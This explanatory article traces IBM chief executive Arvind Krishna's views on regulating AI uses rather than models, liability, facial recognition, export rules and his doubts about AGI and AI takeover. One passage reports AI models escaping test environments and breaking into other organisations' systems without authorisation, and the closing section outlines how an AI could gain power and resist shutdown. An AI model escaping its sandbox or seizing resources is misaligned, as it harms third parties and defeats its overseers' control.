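# Arvind Krishna's public statements on AI regulation, risk and open models

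## Who is Arvind Krishna, and what was IBM's position on AI when he took over?

Arvind Krishna is the chairman, president and chief executive of IBM, the American computer company, which he has led since April 2020. Since 2023 he has publicly argued that governments should regulate risky uses of artificial intelligence, such as deciding who gets a loan, rather than the technology itself. He considers fears of an AI takeover far-fetched, and he opposes a licensing regime, under which developers would need a government permit before they build or release certain models. IBM had already named the approach of regulating risky uses, and published a policy paper on it, before it announced his appointment.

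Krishna is an engineer who has spent his career at IBM. He joined in 1990, after a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and worked on data storage and management for more than two decades, according to Morris (2020), in *What you need to know about new IBM CEO Arvind Krishna*. He became a senior vice president in 2015, took a leading role in the cloud computing business in 2017 and headed IBM's research division. IBM's official biography, *Arvind Krishna*, says he also founded its security software business. His best-known deal is the $34 billion purchase in 2019 of Red Hat, whose business is based on open-source software (code that anyone may read, change and reuse). IBM announced on 30 January 2020 that its board had elected him chief executive from 6 April, in a statement reprinted in Light Reading's *IBM CEO Rometty Steps Down, Cloud Boss Arvind Krishna Named New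 Chief* (2020).

Krishna took over a company in trouble. According to Morris, profits fell 43% over eight years under his predecessor, Ginni Rometty. IBM had come late to cloud computing, and Watson, the AI system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had yet to bring in much new revenue. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, Krishna said IBM had tried to sell Watson as one huge finished application when it should have sold building blocks. He added that IBM had then picked health care, perhaps the hardest field, when nobody at the company sold to doctors or dealt with the drug regulator.

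### What IBM sells

IBM sells software, consulting and mainframe computers to other organisations, and has no consumer chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. In *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, Krishna told Perrigo (2025) that IBM is "a B2B company", meaning business-to-business.

A company's position in the AI industry determines which rules would apply to it, and the debate uses specific terms to describe that position. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run the model on their own machines, though its training data and code may stay secret. The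 creator is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the company that uses it for a task. If a bank buys a model from IBM and uses it to screen mortgage applications, IBM is the creator and the bank is the deployer.

IBM develops AI on a modest scale, building small models for particular business tasks and publishing them as open models. It does not try to build frontier models. When Krishna said in the 2026 interview that "we are not a foundation model provider", he must have meant that IBM does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

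Krishna told Perrigo that IBM made this choice around 2020 because of cost. He said the cost of running a model grows with the square of its size, so a model with 1 trillion parameters costs 10,000 times as much to run as one with 10 billion, and hardly any business would pay that for an answer 1% better. He seems to have overstated the difference. The cost of running a conventional model rises roughly in proportion to its size, which would make the larger model about 100 times as expensive to run, the figure Krishna himself gave in 2026. The square is a fair rule of thumb for training, where a bigger model also needs more text. His commercial argument still holds, because a hundredfold difference matters to a company that processes millions of documents.

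So a rule that covered only frontier developers would barely affect IBM, but one that covered deployers would apply to its customers, and to IBM where it uses AI itself.

### Precision regulation, January 2020

IBM calls its policy "precision regulation", a phrase that goes back to 2019. In September 2020 Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, referred to "our call last year for precision regulation", as quoted in Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology*. IBM applied the phrase to harmful online content and to facial recognition before applying it to AI in general.

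*IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) set out the general version on 21 January 2020, nine days before IBM named Krishna as its next chief executive. Hagemann and Leclerc were the two directors of the IBM Policy Lab, which Rometty formally launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IBM publicised the event in MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) presented the proposal as a push for business to help government write anti-bias rules.

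IBM (2023) later posted a slightly reworded copy of the essay. The basic idea is that duties should grow with the risk of the application, and that the risk depends on the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily the end user relies on the system. Five rules for companies follow:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for risk assessments and for limiting harm.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. Every company makes a quick initial assessment, and high-risk uses then need a detailed one that auditors can check.
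3. Don't hide the AI. Companies disclose the purpose of a system, but need not reveal source code or trade secrets.
4. Explain the AI. A system that makes recommendations with serious consequences for people should be able to show how it reached them, which means keeping records of training and input data.
5. Test for bias, before release and afterwards.

The proposal was milder than the word "regulation" suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted governments to encourage bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", through standards bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies that certified themselves to recognised standards might get some protection from liability. They also cited a poll in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred a "precision regulation approach" and fewer than 10% wanted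 broad regulation of technology. They did not print the question, and if it used the word "precision", it made that option sound more appealing.

The essay's division of companies into two groups is also out of date. Hagemann and Leclerc separated "providers", who contribute research, tools and software interfaces, from "owners", who train, control and operate the models in commercial use. Grouping training with deployment made sense when a bank trained its own credit model, but with foundation models, another company does the training long before anyone knows all the uses. The main difficulty with regulating uses is that the rules may not address harms that begin in training, a problem IBM had little reason to face in January 2020.

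### The facial recognition letter, June 2020

Krishna's first public act on AI policy as chief executive concerned facial recognition. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM sent Congress a letter signed by Krishna (IBM, 2020). It was addressed to five Democrats behind the Justice in Policing Act, including Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris, and copied to the leaders of both parties.

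Most of the letter is about race, policing and education rather than AI. Krishna opened with a 1953 order by Thomas J. Watson Jr., then IBM's president, to hire people regardless of race. He asked Congress to bring more police misconduct cases into federal court, to change the doctrine of qualified immunity, which shields officers from damages claims, and to set up a federal register of misconduct. He wanted states that take federal money to report more about their officers' use of deadly force. He also asked for more P-TECH schools, a programme IBM had developed, and for federal Pell Grants to cover job training, including for prisoners.

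In the part on technology, Krishna wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He said IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors', for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. He asked for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American police should use facial recognition, but not for a ban. He also called AI a powerful tool for keeping citizens safe, and wanted both vendors and users to test it for bias and have the tests audited and reported. He recommended body cameras and data analytics as well.

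One press account described a broader withdrawal than Krishna had, and another described a narrower one. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) reproduces an extract from The Verge, which reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, something Krishna had not written. Axios reported that IBM would stop marketing the products but continue supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

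IBM had practical as well as moral reasons to leave facial recognition. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, recalled a 2018 finding that IBM's system made errors on 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A contemporary commentary, *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, predicted that IBM would lose some sales but avoid the lawsuits and boycotts that such products invite.

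The withdrawal seems slightly inconsistent with precision regulation. In 2019 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Hagemann had argued in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* against "blanket bans" on a technology with many harmless uses. They distinguished detection, which checks whether a picture contains a face, from authentication, which compares a face with one stored profile to unlock a phone, and from matching, which compares it with a whole database. They thought police could use matching if the police published regular reports and a human checked the results. A year later Krishna withdrew a product altogether, regardless of how customers intended to use it. The two positions are consistent if the problem was that the product was "general purpose", since a vendor cannot choose how customers use such a tool, but Krishna did not explain the withdrawal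 that way.

In September 2020 IBM asked the Commerce Department for export controls on facial recognition. Padilla told Shepardson (2020), in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, that the government should concentrate on "one to many" systems, which match a face against a database. On 1 March 2021 Padilla wrote to Congress again, in support of the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act.

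### Did the British contract break the promise?

On 28 June 2023 IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract with the Home Office, the UK ministry for policing and immigration, to run a platform for matching biometric data. The award notice lists five stages, and the early ones concern fingerprints (Home Office, 2023). Stage three moves immigration records onto new fingerprint and face algorithms, as an "enabler" for police face matching. Stage five is described only as "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case." The ministry first valued the contract at £65.7 million and later corrected this to £54.7 million.

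In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation published with The Verge, Wilding contrasted the contract with Krishna's letter. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti denied that the two conflicted. He said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects using stored fingerprints and photographs, and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no form of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law.

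IBM can defend the sale on the wording of Krishna's letter. He gave up "general purpose IBM" software, and a system built for one ministry is not general purpose in any ordinary sense. The Home Office's notice did not name the maker of the face algorithm, and if another company supplies it, IBM is not selling its own facial recognition software. Looking up a suspect's photograph is also quite different from mass surveillance. But IBM never defined "general purpose", as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out, and a definition offered after the sale would look as if it had been chosen to justify it.

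In September 2020, IBM described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. Less than three years later, it agreed to deliver one-to-many matching for police. That contract is much harder to reconcile with the September 2020 statement than with the letter, whose text allows it, although most readers understood the letter differently. The contract best fits IBM's 2019 position that police matching was acceptable with safeguards. Anyone weighing Krishna's later promises should probably check their qualifying adjectives first.

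### Montgomery before the Senate, May 2023

Six weeks before that signature, on 16 May 2023, Montgomery presented IBM's view of AI regulation to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. ChatGPT had been out for half a year. She testified alongside Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability, and Marcus suggested a cabinet-level agency for AI (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Montgomery wanted neither as a starting point, and told Senator Dick Durbin that AI should be regulated "at the point of risk", where technology meets society.

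Her prepared text, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023), compares AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend on their use and hardly at all on the wrench. The analogy works for a credit model. It is weaker for a general system that can itself write malicious code, because such a system can become more dangerous as its maker improves it, while a wrench does not. Altman's threshold was aimed at that kind of change.

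She asked Congress for stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, a clear list of which uses count as high-risk, disclosure when people are dealing with an AI system, and impact assessments, including bias tests, for high-risk uses. She rejected the six-month pause in training the most powerful models that an open letter had called for that March, arguing that "these systems are within our control today". Later that year, Krishna reduced the message to three rules of his own.

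In one sentence of her written testimony, Montgomery said developers should disclose technical information about a model's development and performance and about the data used to train it. This goes beyond regulating how AI is used, because the model's creator would have to disclose the information whatever the use. In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc had asked companies to disclose little more than a system's purpose. Montgomery left the sentence out of her spoken opening, but she returned to training data when Senator Josh Hawley asked about personal information.

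She also cited IBM's decision to end its facial recognition products as proof that its internal AI Ethics Board had real influence. She wrote that the board had considered "the risk posed by the technology" and the public debate about its use.

Montgomery answered further questions from the senators on 5 June. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) contains two requests that appear in neither the 2020 essay nor the testimony. IBM wanted federal law to override state laws on the same concerns, and it wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules, with no right for private citizens to sue under them. Altman had called for a new liability framework. Montgomery thought existing common law would settle most cases, but she did not want AI to be covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Under IBM's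 proposals, someone whom an AI system had wrongly refused a loan could complain to a federal agency or sue under older law. They could not sue under the new rules, and their state would have little room to give them that right.

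## What does Krishna want governments to regulate, and how has that changed?

Krishna set out his own position in autumn 2023, in a short essay urging Congress and the Biden administration to pass "smart regulation now". Newspapers abroad also ran it under his name, among them Inquirer Business, as *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), on 10 October. The essay has three rules:

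1. Regulate the risk of AI and leave the algorithms alone.
2. Hold both creators and deployers liable for harm.
3. Support open models, and do not set up a licensing regime.

Krishna opposed licences mainly because he thought they would entrench a few large companies. The rule about risk is a shorter version of IBM's precision regulation. His examples of high-risk uses were spreading misinformation, biased lending and election interference. He cited semiconductors as a precedent: "we have never licensed the invention of new chips", he wrote, and governments regulate their use instead.

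The chip precedent only partly supports him. Nobody needs a permit to invent a chip, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips above a set level of computing performance. A company needs a licence to ship one to China, even if the buyer plans a harmless use. Because the rule depends on what the chip can do, it is closer to the capability threshold Altman proposed to the Senate than to a rule about uses.

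Krishna wrote that a company using AI to make hiring decisions cannot claim immunity from discrimination charges, and that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the damage. He cited Section 230 as a warning against creating another broad legal shield "irrespective of reasonable care". That phrase suggests a negligence standard, under which a company pays damages only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it would pay for harm its product caused even if it had been careful. Krishna did not say which standard he wanted, though the choice would greatly affect who wins in court.

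### One model, two customers

Suppose IBM sells the same language model to a restaurant guide, which uses it to suggest places for dinner, and to a bank, which uses it to screen loan applicants. A rule on algorithms would treat both uses alike because the model is the same.

Krishna's scheme would require very little of the restaurant guide, because the worst likely outcome is a bad meal. If the details come from IBM's 2020 paper, the guide's operator would have to make a quick risk assessment and tell people that they are dealing with AI. The bank would have to make a detailed assessment, test for bias before and after it starts using the system, and keep the records it needs to explain a refusal.

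If a bank uses a general model without testing it for bias and turns down qualified Black applicants as a result, the bank pays, just as it would if a loan officer had discriminated. If IBM sold the model as a credit tool and hid a flaw it knew about, IBM should pay too.

In a harder case in between, the model might have learned from its training text to associate certain names with unpaid debts. IBM never tested it for lending, because it sold a general model. The bank tested it on past customers and found nothing wrong. Perhaps nobody would pay under a negligence standard. Strict liability would make someone pay, but Krishna gave no way to decide who. Adaptable models make this kind of case more likely, because only the creator knows the model and only the deployer knows how it is used.

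### Liability and safety tests in 2023

That autumn in Washington, Krishna argued that tech companies should be legally liable for AI. In September he joined the heads of Meta, Google and other companies at a forum where senators asked for advice on AI. In October he told Politico, in *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, that two thousand years of economic history showed that legal liability makes people more accountable. He conceded that this view probably did not make him popular with everybody. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce such liability.

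He also conceded that IBM would face legal risk, though he thought its exposure was limited. IBM mostly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law, while anyone can use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama. The rule he proposed would therefore probably have hurt his competitors more than IBM. But IBM had just promised to protect business customers who faced copyright claims over its generative AI, as Microsoft had done earlier. The promise could cost IBM money, and Krishna said it would "accelerate the market".

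On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). Krishna went to the White House for the signing. In his official statement, *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, he praised the order's use of federal purchasing power to set standards and its support for research on the safety of foundation models. According to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023), he told CNBC that he had no concerns about sharing test results, but worried that the government might expose trade secrets by putting the results in a public database. He went further than the order by asking for legislation on liability: "if your models do bad things, you can get sued."

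This is hard to reconcile with his first rule, on algorithms. A company that must report test results before release has a duty tied to the model itself, before anyone has applied for a loan and perhaps before the bank has bought the model. The requirement can fairly be defended as consistent with his rule against licences, because reporting is not the same as asking permission. But the rule on algorithms concerns what triggers a duty, however light that duty is. In practice, Krishna was already more flexible than his slogan, accepting light, confidential duties on models as well as heavier ones on risky uses.

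The duty was also easy for IBM to accept. The order's reporting requirement covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. IBM builds models with about 8 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is roughly 1/200 of the threshold.

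In September 2023, IBM also joined Adobe, Nvidia and others in a voluntary White House pledge that included internal and external testing of models but carried no penalties. The Verge covered the pledge in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

### Dial-up modems

At the Milken Institute's conference in May 2024, Krishna said governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and make people who develop models accountable for what the models can do. He argued that if governments regulate a digital technology, it will go offshore. He compared regulating AI technology to regulating dial-up modems in 1995, and asked, "How useful would that have been", as quoted in Jacobino's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*.

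The United States did regulate dial-up modems in 1995. Manufacturers had to register them with the Federal Communications Commission and show that they would not damage the telephone network. The rule applied to the device regardless of what its owner did online, and the internet still grew. Krishna could fairly reply that this was a narrow technical standard and that nobody tried to foresee every use of a modem. But that reply would limit his objection to clumsy rules on technology, and he would need a separate argument against careful ones.

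His point about going offshore is better. A lending rule applies to a bank in Ohio wherever its model was trained, which is an advantage of regulating uses. But the same point counts against his second rule, because an American borrower will find it hard to sue a foreign developer that has put a model online for anyone to download.

### From new laws to existing ones

By October 2025 Krishna was asking for less regulation. That July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium, backed by Senator Ted Cruz, that would have temporarily barred states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna said he was sorry the moratorium had failed, because IBM believed in federal legislation. When Axios asked what AI regulations the federal government should impose, he named no new ones. He said existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse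 and consumer finance would catch anyone who tried "to purposefully misuse AI".

The word "purposefully" excludes most cases like the loan example. A bank with a biased model is usually not trying to deceive anyone, so fraud law does not help the applicant. Fair-lending law might, depending on how regulators and courts treat unintentional discrimination.

His regret about the moratorium is also odd because the moratorium would have put on hold laws similar to his own proposal. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. It set duties by use and divided them between the creator and the deployer, very nearly as Krishna had proposed the year before.

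IBM has a respectable reason for wanting one national rule, since a company that sells in fifty states could otherwise face fifty definitions of high risk. Montgomery had already told the Senate in 2023 that federal law should override state law. *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (Axios, 2025) reports that IBM asked for this again in its March 2025 submission to the White House. But the 2023 request came with a list of new federal duties to replace the state ones, which a moratorium alone does not provide.

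Similarly, the rest of IBM's submission (2025) put the adoption of American open-source AI first and asked for an approach that "protects consumers without stifling innovation". IBM wanted export controls on hardware but not on model weights. It also supported a risk-based policy without mandatory third-party audits, according to Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025). In 2020 IBM had wanted companies to assess high-risk uses in a form that auditors could check. Without mandatory audits, the bank in the example could assess its own AI use with no outside review.

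IBM kept Krishna's earlier position in the Philippines, where it reissued his 2023 essay, again under his name, in April 2025, a month after the submission. In Daily Tribune's *IBM urges gov't to craft smart AI regulation* (2025), he calls on policy leaders to enact regulation "now", with all three rules intact. Like the 2023 Philippine version, the essay omits the line about Section 230, presumably because it concerns an American law. Other IBM executives had also promoted this approach. On the first day of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Nicola Hodson, who ran IBM in the UK, published an article with the trade association techUK (2023) calling for rules on specific high-risk uses rather than on algorithms.

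By October 2026 the emphasis had shifted in India as well. In IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), Sandip Patel, who runs IBM there, praised the government for not stifling investment and said little about new rules. He talked mostly about how companies should govern their own models, and mentioned that Infosys had replaced its own governance system with IBM's. Krishna's 2023 essay also promoted watsonx, the IBM platform that helps companies monitor their AI. Because IBM sells tools for the record-keeping that precision regulation would require, it has a reason to favor rules on deployers, so its recent lack of interest in new ones is a little surprising.

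### The "Goldilocks" order

In May 2026 the government was reviewing models from Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Krishna told Fox Business, in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, that banking, health care and telecoms regulators had always governed use cases and could continue to. He also accepted the security reviews, provided they took only "a few days or a few weeks", but did not want a "bloated bureaucracy".

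President Trump signed an executive order on such reviews at the start of June. He had scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in May he had called off a signing ceremony because he thought an earlier draft might make America lose its lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. That draft gave the government 90 days to examine a frontier model before release. The final order cut this to 30, according to PPC Land, and companies take part voluntarily.

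Krishna backed the order on 3 June at an event in New York, which Axios covered in *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). He said it hit the "Goldilocks" spot. He also said light guardrails should let the government "come and intercede" when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*. He suggested that compliance is not entirely voluntary, remarking in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order* that it is hard to say no to a president and that federal agencies can refuse to buy from a company that does not comply.

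That goes beyond what he accepted in 2023. Under Biden's order, the government received test results. Krishna was now endorsing a review before release, in which an official may intervene and a large customer may stop buying. This is still not a licence, because a company can legally refuse and publish its model, though the difference may be small for a company that depends on federal contracts.

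### Principle or emphasis?

Much of Krishna's position has stayed the same. He has always preferred rules on how AI is used. He welcomed executive orders from two presidents who disagreed on most things, and both times he pointed to federal purchasing as the way to enforce them. He tolerated quick government checks on models from the start and has become more tolerant of them over time.

Krishna has stopped asking for new law on liability. In 2023 he told CNBC that he wanted legislation to make companies liable for their models, but he did not repeat the request in his 2025 Axios interview, despite an obvious opening to do so. The 2025 interview is consistent with his second rule if "not immune to liability" means only that Congress should not create a new shield, but that reading does not account for his 2023 request. This seems to be a real retreat on liability, and more than a shift of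 emphasis, because without new legislation his second rule adds little to existing law.

Krishna's reasons for retreating are unclear. The administration had changed, and a call for new legal duties would have had little support in the White House. He may also have concluded that existing laws work better than he had thought, though he gave Axios no examples of this.

### Danger before anyone picks a use

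The main objection to regulating uses is that a general model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, which also weakens Montgomery's wrench analogy. If someone steals a model that can break into computer systems, or the model misbehaves during testing, there is no deployer to regulate.

This has already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The models' makers were testing them, not using them to screen loans or recommend restaurants. One could stretch the word "use" to include testing, but then every model would have a regulated use from the start, and the distinction between the technology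 and its uses would no longer matter.

The European Union's AI Act deals with the problem by regulating both uses and models. It lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, and puts duties on those who build and deploy systems for them. Whatever a general-purpose model is used for, its maker must document how it works, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the maker must also test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The 8-billion-parameter model above is also below this threshold, at about a twentieth of it.

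IBM initially welcomed the Act. Montgomery praised its risk-based approach when the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, and in 2025 IBM signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Krishna has been more critical. In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (16 November 2026), he said that over-regulation in Europe had left "no ecosystem at all", and that Europe was the only place where regulation was strict enough to hurt innovation. That is an exaggeration, since France has Mistral, a well-known developer of open-weight models. China requires companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them before launch, and it still has an AI industry.

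Krishna did not say which European rules he meant. His complaint fits his first rule if he meant the duties on models, but if he meant the duties on high-risk uses, he was criticizing the largest attempt yet at the kind of regulation IBM has asked for since 2020.

Krishna's best answer to the objection is liability. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test and secure its model, and it usually knows the model better than a regulator does. Liability can also cover harm that happens before a model has customers. For example, the organisations that Claude broke into could sue Anthropic. Similar reasoning applies to copyright. Montgomery told senators that developers should train only on lawfully accessed data, and Krishna thought developers would respect copyright more if they could be taken to court.

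For ordinary harms this is a good answer. It gets weaker as the harm gets bigger, because no court can make a company pay more than it has. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has little reason to guard against an even larger one. Victims also need to trace the damage to a particular model, which is difficult when an anonymous person has run an open-weight model at home. The answer also depends on the liability law that Krishna stopped asking for in America. Europe is closer to having it. A 2024 directive makes producers of defective software, including AI, strictly liable when it injures people or damages their property, and gives member states until December 2026 to write this into national law.

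The White House has since moved towards controls on models too, though by agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

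IBM did not sign the accord, but this is probably weak evidence of Krishna's views, since IBM does not build frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord had no penalties or timetable, but in early December Trump's AI task force met the six signatories and set a deadline for external auditors, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Krishna called the June order "not quite voluntary", a description that would also fit the accord.

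## Why does he reject the idea that AI could take over or end humanity?

Regulating only the uses of AI makes most sense if AI stays under human control, and Krishna is confident that it will. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he called the idea that AI systems could conspire to attack people "far-fetched", as Armitage reported in *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI* (2023). At IBM's Think conference in May 2025, according to AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI*, he called it "ludicrous" that AI would become autonomous and take over like Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

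Krishna has made two other claims that are easy to confuse with this one, though someone could accept any one of the three and reject the other two. In December 2025 he said that today's methods have almost no chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. He has also said since 2023 that people may misuse AI to do serious harm.

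Krishna has argued at some length for his view of AGI, but has hardly argued for his view that AI won't take over. Armitage reported that he called the idea "far-fetched", but reported no argument for it. At the Think conference, Krishna mentioned Skynet and then went straight on to managing "digital workers", AI agents that he expects to outnumber human workers ten to one. He probably assumes that AI would have to reach AGI before it could take over.

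### Why he thinks language models fall short

In a podcast interview published as The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, Krishna put the odds that "the current set of known technologies" leads to AGI at 0 to 1%. His main reason is that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are statistical. They learn from huge amounts of text which words are likely to come next, and a likely answer can be false, whereas a calculator follows a rule that gives the right answer every time.

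Krishna thinks AGI would require researchers to combine language models with "hard knowledge", meaning what people have discovered over thousands of years. Even then he would only say "maybe". He expects another breakthrough at some point, probably from universities, and points out that nobody in 2016 could have predicted today's language models.

That last point weakens his case against AGI in general. If nobody predicted language models, nobody can rule out that researchers will find the missing method in 2028. As a hypothetical example, if they had a 40% chance of finding it within 15 years, and it had a 50% chance of being enough, the chance of AGI from that method would be 20%. Krishna could agree with that and still keep his estimate of 0 to 1% for known methods.

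It is also unclear what he counts as known technology. By December 2025, AI companies were training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and connecting them to calculators, search engines and proof checkers. A language model that uses a calculator combines statistics with fixed rules. If Krishna counts such systems as known technology, his main objection to them is much weaker. If he doesn't, his estimate is about a kind of system the leading companies had already moved beyond.

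The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is a good test of his objection. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

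Krishna could fairly say this supports him, because a language model worked with a strict, rule-based checker. But Lean has existed since 2013, so the combination used known technology, and it helped produce hard knowledge that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. The proof is still far from AGI, since a person steered the work and few other fields have anything like a proof checker. Krishna's own example of what AI lacks is the ability to understand what motivates a particular client. He thinks that is more than ten years away, and no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Even so, 1% now looks too low as an upper limit.

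### The $8 trillion sum

In the same interview, Krishna argued that companies chasing AGI will not earn back what they plan to spend. His calculation has three steps:

1. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion.
2. Companies have announced about 100 gigawatts, which comes to 100 × $80 billion, or $8 trillion.
3. Paying the interest on $8 trillion takes roughly $800 billion of profit a year.

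The third step assumes an interest rate of 10%. That is high for a loan to Google or Microsoft, though investors may well want that much from a risky project. At 5%, the interest would be $400 billion a year. The cost per gigawatt is also uncertain. In *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, Morgan (2025) had heard $50 billion and thought $80 billion a bit high. At $50 billion per gigawatt and 5% interest, the companies would need $250 billion a year, less than a third of Krishna's figure.

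On the other hand, Krishna left out the cost of replacing equipment. He said that chips last about five years and that roughly half the investment, such as buildings and power plants, lasts longer. Replacing $4 trillion of equipment every five years would cost another $800 billion a year. His total is therefore rough, but it isn't obviously biased against the AI companies.

It is less clear that anyone will build 100 gigawatts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world's data centres used about 55 gigawatts, of which 14%, or just under 8 gigawatts, was for AI. The largest companies were investing about $380 billion a year in AI infrastructure, so they would need 21 years to spend $8 trillion. Krishna updated his calculation for Masters of Scale in June 2026. The plans had grown to 125 gigawatts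 and $8 trillion to $12 trillion, which he thought would require close to $1 trillion of profit, and he described them as "verbal promises".

Krishna's calculation is very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. People around the world earn more than $50 trillion a year from their work, so a company whose AI could do nearly all intellectual work would need less than 2% of that to make $800 billion. The investment looks hopeless only to someone who already doubts that AGI is coming. Krishna seems to understand this, since he said each company is betting that it will get the entire market.

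It is even weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Telecoms companies lost fortunes on fibre-optic cable around 2000, but the internet still ran on it. Krishna himself used this example to argue that when an investment falls to 30 cents on the dollar, someone else can buy it and profit. If AI companies suffer similar losses, the new owners will get a lot of computing power cheaply. He also expects computing to become perhaps 30 times cheaper within about five years, so a model too expensive for anyone to train today may be affordable in 2031.

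Poor returns could still make AI safer for a while. If investors lose money and stop paying for larger models, progress will slow and researchers will have more time to work on safety.

### Does takeover require AGI?

If Krishna is right about AGI, he has a decent argument against a takeover any time soon. To take over, an AI system would have to gain power and keep it while people tried to switch it off. It would need to make long-term plans, get money and computers, and keep power stations running or persuade people to run them. A system that could do all of this would be close to AGI by definition.

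An AI would need far less capability to cause serious harm than to take over or end humanity. NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself through company networks in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage without any AI. A model that was excellent at hacking could do far more, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

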